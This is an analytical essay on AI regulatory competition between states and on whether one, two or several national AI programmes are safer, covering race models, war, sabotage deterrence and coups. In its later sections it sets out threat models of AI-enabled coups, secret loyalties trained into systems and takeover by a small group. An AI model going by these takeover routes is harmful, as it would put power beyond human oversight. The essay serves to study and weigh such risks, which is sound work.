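Loosening its rules changes a state's own result by g − h, the business it gains minus the harm it suffers at home, whatever the other state does. If g is 1 and h is 2, loosening leaves a state 1 worse off, so both stay strict and get 0. If the other state is lax, a state gets −3 by staying strict and −4 by loosening too. In this game, then, China's rules don't affect whether another state gains by loosening its own. Politicians often argue that strict rules are pointless if China has none, but they would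 have to show that the business at stake is worth more than the harm the rules prevent at home.

The result changes if most of the harm falls abroad. Suppose a lax state still causes 4 units of harm in total, but only 0.5 at home and 3.5 in the other state. Both states then loosen their rules even when g is only 1, and they end at −4 again. If 3.5 falls at home and 0.5 abroad, both stay strict even when g is 3. Governments are therefore likely to be strictest about dangers to their own hospitals, banks and armies, and more relaxed about dangers shared by the whole world.

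Real governments face this choice every year, which makes cooperation easier. With g at 3 and h at 2, a state that breaks an understanding to keep its rules strict gains 1 in the first year. If the other state responds by staying lax for good, the state that cheated loses 4 in every later year. Cheating is worthwhile only if the government values each year less than a fifth as much as the year before. But the threat of retaliation fails if the other state cannot see the cheating, or if one year's lead in AI would be decisive.

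The game also assumes that a lax state can take business from a strict one, but this depends on the kind of rule. A company can avoid a French limit on training models by training them in Texas, but it has to follow French rules on what it may sell in France unless it gives up its French customers. The AI Act mostly applies to what companies sell or put to use in the EU, wherever they developed it, so a company that moves to America avoids less regulation than people often suppose.

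### Whether companies move

There is better evidence on data protection rules than on AI rules, which are too new for good studies. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in young EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the GDPR and that the number of new ones fell by half.

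These effects are large, but they do not show that the business went to another country. Investors may have put the money into something else or not invested it at all. The strict state lost investment, but nobody knows how much the lax states gained.

The evidence on AI is mostly anecdotal. Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, according to Lancieri and colleagues. The AI Now Institute reports that OpenAI has threatened to relocate if the US government does not give it enough support. The threat is easy to make but would be hard to carry out, because OpenAI depends on AI compute, and the United States has most of the world's supply. Manus did move from China to Singapore, but the Chinese government still undid its sale.

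Companies seem to respond to strict AI rules more often by delaying a product than by moving to another country. A delay hurts consumers in the strict country, which puts some pressure on its government, but it doesn't give another country any jobs or taxes. This suggests that looser AI rules attract less business from other countries than companies' warnings imply. They could attract more if a strict government limited the development of models as well as their sale.

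### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

The Trump administration began by removing AI rules. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered vetting new models before their release. Axios reported that leading companies were cooperating, partly to avoid more drastic measures.

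*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing ceremony for the resulting executive order on 21 May, then cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called to argue that a 90-day review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

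On 2 June, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the May draft. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The other notable change gave the Commerce Secretary a consulting role.

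The objections shortened the review by two-thirds, but the May draft had already made it voluntary and included the sentence ruling out any authority for compulsory licensing. Sacks reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, China may have mattered less than his public explanation suggested.

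The review would have delayed the release of a finished model by ninety days. That is a long time when Britain's AI Security Institute thinks the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are four to seven months behind the leaders. But American laboratories could have kept training their next models during the review, while Chinese competitors waited longer for a public model to copy. The delay would have cost American companies some sales and kept useful tools from their customers, without necessarily reducing the lead in research.

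A company that joined such a voluntary review would also have released its models later than an American rival that did not. A compulsory review would have avoided this by delaying everyone equally, so the industry's concern about competition is partly an argument against voluntary rules.

### Tightening for security reasons

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued a directive to cut off foreign users, which took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. This was far more intrusive than a 90-day review. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) attributes the shutdown to a private letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, apparently prompted by fears that users could bypass the model's safeguards and by a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Two important decisions within a month seem to have depended partly on phone calls.

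The cut-off fits the game if officials thought the harm would fall on Americans. A model that helps foreign hackers threatens American companies, so the government had a reason to be strict whatever China did. Security concerns also led the United States to limit chip sales, Britain to plan inspections of foreign AI developers, and China to limit engineers' travel. Competition over national security can therefore lead states to tighten rules as well as loosen them, although these measures mostly control who has access to a technology rather than how safely companies develop it.

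The US government's safety rules have remained voluntary. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials planned to share the details of the framework for vetting models only with a select group of companies. Other countries cannot easily copy a framework they have not seen, so it is unlikely to influence them as the EU's laws do.

On 29 September Trump signed a more public accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to examine the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

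Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord after suggesting the idea to Trump at a state dinner for Xi Jinping (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. In December the six signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

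The accord makes American rules somewhat stricter, since companies now have public promises to keep. But a company that breaks a promise risks mainly embarrassment, and the executives who wrote and signed the promises can decide how burdensome to make them.

### State laws and the bills in Congress

American states can also regulate AI, and the federal government has tried to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. But in December Trump signed an order against such rules. It set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats the December order as background to the order of June 2026.

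Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws. An executive order cannot do this by itself, so states could keep their laws unless a court struck them down or Congress acted. Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their contest with China. A single set of national rules could address this problem and still be strict, but an order that targets state laws without replacing them leaves weaker rules overall.

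States' behaviour does not fit well with the theory that governments loosen rules to keep companies. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, after opponents warned that it would drive companies away. The fear of losing companies may therefore have limited how strict California was, but it did not stop the state from regulating. A state that already attracts engineers and investors can regulate more strictly than one still trying to attract them.

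By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in who would test the models and what developers would have to do.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
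|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against outsiders |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, which goes much further than a short review. If China had no similar limit, the American one could directly reduce the US lead, and the game's g would be correspondingly large. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time in AI.

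None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The Republicans and Democrats who introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored that version, had not joined the revised one by early December. Only the SAFE AI Act had Republican support, from a single backer.

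The bills show that members of Congress no longer treat competition with China as reason enough to reject every proposed AI rule. They are weaker evidence of what the United States will do, because none had become law and Trump could veto them. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, American developers already need the government's approval in practice, and a law would mainly make the process more predictable.

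### Europe postpones its rules

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, two years after adopting it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover will apply from August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

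The EU's delay of its AI rules looks like regulatory competition, because supporters spoke about protecting Europe's competitiveness. But the EU also had a practical reason, which was that the official technical standards were late. Following these standards is the easiest way for companies to show that they comply. The European bodies writing them had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. If the EU had kept the original date, companies would have had to meet the rules without most of the standards meant to explain how.

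The amendments also added restrictions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and that they include a ban on "nudifying" tools and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, began to apply in August 2025, so the Act's main delay did little to help Mistral compete with OpenAI at the frontier.

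Vera Lúcia Raposo, a lawyer who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU had only bought itself time. Her criticism is evidence that the EU has not abandoned its approach, because she would have welcomed that. A second postponement, after the standards are ready, would be much harder to explain as anything but an attempt to help industry.

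### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label some AI-generated material and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care and lending. Foreign companies must comply too, and the larger ones need a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Korea has copied some of the structure of the EU's AI law, but its weaker penalties give companies less reason to take the rules seriously.

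Japan passed a lighter law in 2025. It directs the government to promote AI and lets officials investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it sets no fines. Japanese leaders said openly that they wanted the country to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Of the three Asian cases, Japan is the clearest example of a government using lenient rules to attract industry, though it had few strict AI rules to loosen.

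China regulates AI more tightly than American opponents of regulation often suggest. It has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022 that China was regulating recommendation systems sooner and more strictly than the EU was likely to. Developers of public chatbots must also satisfy the government about political content, which can delay a launch much as an American safety review can.

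The Chinese government has still made allowances for industry. Its first draft of the chatbot rules, in April 2023, would have required developers to ensure that training data and answers were accurate. The final version, three months later, instead required them to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. Chinese rules also deal much more with what a model says about politics than with whether it could help someone attack a power station. Chinese developers therefore face plenty of regulation, but not all of it would protect other countries.

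### Who benefits from the arms-race argument

The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of an arms race with China has become one of the American AI industry's most valuable assets, because it helps companies resist rules while asking for public money. The institute reports that opponents used this argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. OpenAI has presented wider rights to train on copyrighted material as a matter of national security.

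The institute's history shows that the argument is common and convenient, but not that it defeated those bills, which had other opponents and would have had trouble in a divided Congress anyway. Zuckerberg's role in 2026 is more suggestive, because he warned that a review would help China and then drafted the much milder promises that his own company signed. Whether this was regulatory capture depends on whether a stricter rule would have served the public better.

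The rivalry between the United States and China is real, since China's best models are only months behind and both militaries want the technology. The industry's warnings also sometimes go against its immediate interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies must have better models than China, yet he has also been one of the most outspoken advocates of slowing AI development. Someone can believe in the rivalry without concluding that companies should face fewer rules.

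It is useful to check whether a company still accepts the argument for staying ahead of China when it would lose money by doing so. Restricting chip sales to China is an obvious way to stay ahead, but Nvidia opposed the restrictions because it wanted the Chinese market. For this reason, the AI Now Institute calls the arms race a "double-edged sword" for the industry. Amodei supported the restrictions, though this was easier for him because Anthropic does not sell chips. Companies seem to apply the argument selectively, which is a reason to check it each time they make it, but not to dismiss it.

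The argument that a rule would help China depends on what the rule would delay and whether China would gain from the delay. The argument was weak against the 90-day review, because laboratories could have kept working on their next models. It would be much stronger against an American limit on capabilities, unless China agreed to a similar limit and each country could verify that the other was keeping to it.

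## Whether several national AI programmes are safer than one or two

An American limit on AI capabilities would work better if China adopted one too, and each additional country at the frontier would be another government to persuade. That is a reason to prefer few AI programmes, but having few would also leave a very powerful technology under the control of few people. Whether several programmes are safer than one or two therefore depends on the danger in question.

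Changing the number of national AI programmes can increase some dangers while reducing others. Developers could cause an accident by skipping precautions to finish first. A war could start because a state attacks a rival's AI programme or misjudges the rival's strength. A small group could use AI to take over its own country, or one country could use it to dominate the rest.

| | One programme | Two rivals | Several rivals |
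|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | Little pressure to hurry | Strong pressure if the two are close and hostile | Usually stronger still |
| War | Likeliest while other states can still stop the programme | One rivalry, which both sides watch closely | More rivalries, but a decisive lead is less likely |
| Seized power | Few outside checks | Each state can resist the other | More checks from abroad, but more places where a coup could happen |

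### Why a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

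A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If Δ is 0.3, e is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.6, the second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth just under 0.3. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team has no reason to cut its safety. But if the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking.

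The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent when e is 0.5 and 70 per cent when e is 1. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader chooses complete safety.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead for the best team. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n teams leads the second by an average of 1/(n + 1). When e is 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

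These percentages depend on how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so they are not forecasts. When capabilities run only from 0 to 1, the least skilled team can match the most skilled one by dropping every precaution. If capabilities ran from 0 to 5, the same formulas would give a risk of 19 per cent with two teams and 39 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that having more teams is safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With capabilities from 0 to 5 and an e of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. These conditions do not describe today's AI companies very well, since they publish test results and can try one another's products, although they keep their newest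 models secret.

In the model, the risk is lowest when no team knows even its own capability. With two teams, an e of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk is then 50 per cent instead of 67. Secrecy may help less in reality, because rivals who discover a large gap in capability might compete less hard.

The competitors in the model are teams, not countries, and the United States already has several teams racing one another. If France added a sixth team to a race of five, the average risk would rise only from 83 to 86 per cent. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice depends only on the team directly behind it, so a new American laboratory a week behind the leader could do more harm than a French programme ten months behind.

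Extra programmes can be dangerous even if nobody is in a hurry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor can decide the outcome for everyone. If each programme had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance of at least one making this mistake would be about 10 per cent with two programmes and 23 per cent with five. However, a single programme would have no competitor to notice its errors.

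### When helping a rival backfires

If a close race is dangerous, other countries might try to widen the gap by helping the leader, or avoid helping the laggard. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) suggests that they should sometimes do this and sometimes do the opposite. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology. In each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

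A lagging state holds off deploying its AI if it has little chance of winning or would not much mind losing. Helping such a state catch up raises the risk, because it becomes willing to deploy. But a hostile laggard that could win with what it already has may gamble, and helping it catch up makes it more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare the first state to a runner who is far behind and gives up, and the second to one who is a little closer and might win by cutting a corner.

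This model of a race assumes a finish line and a lasting strategic advantage for whoever crosses it. Chinese companies that release AI models a few months after their American competitors are mostly selling a product, so the comparison would apply only if both governments came to believe that such a finish line was near. China would then resemble the second runner, because it is a few months behind a country with which it has poor relations, and the most dangerous American policy might be one that keeps China just behind.

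Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they can settle into a much more cautious pattern where neither deploys anything while one is ahead. A safety advance that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would deploy more often.

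This is less of a worry between bitter rivals, who may deploy the technology anyway, so it is a weak argument against sharing safety research with China. It is a stronger argument against sharing it between countries that are holding back out of caution. In the model, reducing enmity never raises the risk, so it is a safer policy than trying to adjust the gap.

Stafford and colleagues also tried the model with three states. At intermediate levels of enmity, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie. The effect of adding a third programme therefore depends on the third state's position in the race and on how much the others fear its victory.

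### Whether a race is a game of trust

In the earlier game between regulators, a state could gain by loosening its rules whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this is not true of a race to superintelligence. They start from its supporters' belief that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. Losing control of a system stronger than any army would be fatal to the country that built it. Even if the system obeyed its owners, they could use it against their own government.

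On this view, a state would rather have no race than win one. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with these values for one state:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does better by holding back if the other does too (a payoff of 10 against 2), and by racing if the other races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

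The numbers are only an illustration, and the conclusion depends on them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back. If winning against a state that held back were worth 12, each state would race even if it trusted the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that people who want a race underestimate its dangers, but they do not show that governments value the outcomes as the example assumes.

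Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explore when each kind of game applies. Their model also has two states, and it assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for a state that races, based on surveys of AI researchers. If governments think the harm from losing control would be small compared with the benefits of winning, both race. If they think the harm would be very large, both pause without needing an agreement. In between, either the outcome depends on trust, or the leader pauses and the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

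The temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level, so a country that caught up with the leader could make a pause harder to reach. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, one of which found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the model depends on governments sharing these fears, and a government may see the same risk and still consider a rival's victory worse.

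Trust also becomes harder with more programmes. If a government thinks each rival has an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, it can be only 41 per cent confident that four rivals will all keep it. However, Root (2026) concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, that risks that accumulate for everyone could still create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion.

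### War between two powers or among many

Political scientists argued about the number of great powers long before AI. Waltz thought that two were safer than several, because each knows its main rival, watches it closely, and can respond to a threat by building up its own strength instead of relying on allies. With several powers, each may hope that another will deal with a threat, or an ally may drag it into a war. Waltz accepted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but considered this less dangerous than miscalculation.

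Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). A government has limited attention, so the more powers there are, the less it can give each one. They thought a quarrel needed a certain share of both sides' attention before it could grow into a war. States with many partners would also have more interests in common with the other side in any dispute. They considered such a system more stable than one with two hostile camps, though they did not expect it to last for ever.

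Simple arithmetic shows why the argument is hard to settle. Two states form one pair that could go to war, and five states form ten. If the five divide their attention equally, each gives a quarter of it to each of the others. If a pair's risk of war is proportional to this share, the total risk is 2.5 times as high with five states as with two. If the risk is proportional to the square of the share, the total falls by more than a third.

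History does not settle whether several national AI programmes would be safer than one or two. Europe's several great powers went to war in 1914, while the two superpowers of the Cold War never fought each other directly. But the superpowers also had nuclear weapons, which may explain this better than their number does.

Outsiders can count aircraft and missiles more easily than they can measure an AI model's abilities. Rendall and colleagues warn that two sides could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. More national programmes would give each government more rivals whose abilities it could misjudge.

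A state might also attack because it expects a rival to leap ahead. Katzke and Futerman note that spying makes this less likely, since a state that can steal its rival's models has less need to bomb the data centre. But if spying keeps the race close, winning it brings little benefit. They also cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI, in which the trailing states regularly turned to military force. This is weak evidence of what real governments would do, because a war game shows what its players thought reasonable.

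There are good reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues still think a state might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They add that a race would raise tensions over Taiwan, even with only two AI powers.

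Several programmes of roughly equal strength would make a decisive lead less likely, and so give states less reason to attack one another. But in Armstrong's model, a small lead makes developers take fewer safety precautions, so the same balance can increase the danger of an accident.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that rivals could prevent a dangerous race by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals could secretly damage its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each state would know this and so would not try.

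Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government would need to know what was happening inside a foreign data centre and decide when ordinary research had become a bid for dominance. It might act too early and start a war over a commercial product, or wait until sabotage could no longer stop the rival.

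Sabotage may also fail, as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in their 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places, so an attack might delay the project by only a few weeks. Specialists whom Rendall and colleagues cite disagree about whether cyberattacks could do enough damage. Bombing is more certain to do damage, but the threat of it is less believable, at least between nuclear powers.

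Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that cheap drones can disable such buildings. Clancy and Naugle (2026) report in *AI Sovereignty* that Iran later threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE but did not do so. These events are weak evidence about deterrence between AI powers, because the UAE has no nuclear weapons and Iran was already at war with the United States.

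With more programmes, more states would have the means and the motive to stop a bid for dominance. It would also be harder to tell who was responsible for sabotage. If an American training run failed mysteriously today, China would be the obvious suspect, but with five AI powers the United States might retaliate against the wrong one. A state can also sabotage an AI power without being one itself, so some of this deterrent could exist without any new frontier programmes.

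### Power seized by a few

People who seize power have usually needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could make that help unnecessary. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside a company could train secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, planning or persuasion.

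The argument assumes that AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers and officials, and that a government comes to rely on it. If both happen, a perfectly obedient system would be the most useful one for a coup, so the danger exists even if the models never disobey. Katzke and Futerman therefore want AI to follow constitutional principles that its operators cannot override, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They doubt that anyone could design such a system properly in a secret race.

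Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that merging Western AI companies' efforts into one project would end the race among those companies. A single project might also be easier to protect from spies, though it would be a more valuable target. China might respond by speeding up its own AI development. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would put so much power in one place. Several companies can expose one another's misconduct, and none has the only copy of the most powerful system.

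Aschenbrenner, who expected a US government AI project, prefers a large American lead, part of which the United States could use to make its systems safe. This fits Armstrong's model, in which the leader takes more care when it is further ahead. But Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government uses its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator inside the United States as easily as it could defeat one abroad.

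The number of countries with AI programmes and the number of developers within each country affect the risk of a coup differently. With five AI powers, there would be more places where a coup could succeed. If each had a single national project and an independent 2 per cent chance of a coup in a given decade, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 per cent. However, the other four powers could still resist the new regime. If only one country had an advanced programme, a coup would be less likely, but it might give a small group control of the whole world.

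Five merged national projects would protect the world from one ruler better than they would protect each country's citizens. Those citizens would be safer with several competing companies, independent courts and an army that does not buy all its AI from one supplier. But competing companies would bring back the pressure to hurry.

Some researchers propose a single international project instead. It could avoid rushing, and governments could share control so that no country owned it. Rendall and colleagues compare such proposals to the American plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. An international project would need strong protection against its own managers, because no outside programme could stop them.

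### A model of AI sovereignty

Clancy and Naugle have begun building a model that covers competition between national programmes. It uses system dynamics, which represents a problem as quantities that raise or lower one another over time. For example, a country that builds more data centres needs more electricity. If new power stations take years to build, the resulting shortage of electricity slows further growth. The model has similar feedback loops for chips, water, data and skilled workers.

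Another loop represents rivalry. When a country sees an adversary gaining power from AI, it invests more in its own programme and may try to damage the adversary's. The adversary does the same. Clancy and Naugle suggest that this could lead to an arms race, in which each side could attack targets ranging from power supplies to engineers.

Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that states will compete over it, so their model is not evidence that such a race will happen. The model so far consists of diagrams and hand-drawn curves. They have not run a simulation, so the S-shaped growth curves show only what they expect. They call the work preliminary and plan a version with numbers.

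The model also cannot yet be used to compare two programmes with five, because it includes only one country and one adversary. Its measure of sovereignty can mislead too, because part of it divides the computing power that a country controls by all the computing power available to it. A country with one small domestic data centre would score 100 per cent on this part. If it then rented nine similar ones from abroad, its score would fall to 10 per cent, although it would still control as much computing power as before. Clancy and Naugle measure national power separately, which partly addresses this problem.

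The diagrams are still useful as a list of things to check. They show delays, which a count of chips leaves out. A country may get chips in months and then wait years for the electricity to run them. To turn the model into evidence, Clancy and Naugle would need to estimate each delay, run the simulation and check whether it reproduced a past development, such as the growth of China's computing power after the 2022 export controls.

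### Coalitions of middle powers

The most plausible way to create a third pole is for middle powers to combine. Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the United States and China have together acquired more AI compute since 2022 than China has. A coalition that pooled all their chips would have plenty to train a frontier model. A coalition that included the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would also control most of the factories and machines that make advanced chips. It would still rely on American chip designs and design software, so it would be badly hurt if the United States cut off access.

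A programme run by American allies would probably create less pressure to rush than one run by an enemy. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon. In Armstrong's terms, enmity (e) would be low, and when it is low enough, a leader can be completely safe with a small lead. But alliances can weaken, and a coalition formed because its members no longer trusted Washington would begin with more enmity than Britain and the United States have had in the past.

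Middle powers could instead use their position in the supply chain to bargain with both leaders. They could supply chips and chipmaking machines only to developers that accept outside safety inspections. This would add no competitor to the race and could slow the existing ones, but it would be very hard to organise. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of these machines in 2023 under American pressure, and a South Korean memory maker would lose one of its best customers if it stopped supplying Nvidia. Any member that left the coalition could also take business from those that stayed.

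*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that might appeal to countries unable to lead. The lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. This resembles the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. A middle power could similarly give up training frontier models in exchange for guaranteed use of the best ones. But after the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026, an American guarantee would need to be very strong to be convincing.

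### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two existing leaders, have at least agreed to talk. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a broader plan for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the talks would cover risks and benefits, and that the governments would also set up a communication channel.

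Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that the Chinese account of the meeting emphasised preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Misuse is the easiest part of the problem to agree on, because neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have dangerous models. Agreeing to slow their own programmes would be much harder. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

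A communication channel could still reduce the danger of war. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese power company's network by accident, officials could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. The channel would do little to stop developers from rushing, since they would be under the same pressure to release their next models.

An agreement to slow down would need a way to check that both sides were keeping it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems doubtful while companies train their most advanced models in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually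 let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make limits on chips less useful.

The two governments may also have less of a race to stop than American politicians suggest. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. There are some contrary signs, such as the plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but that is a company's plan rather than a national programme. If American leaders treat it as a national programme and speed up, China may speed up too, so believing in a race could help cause one.

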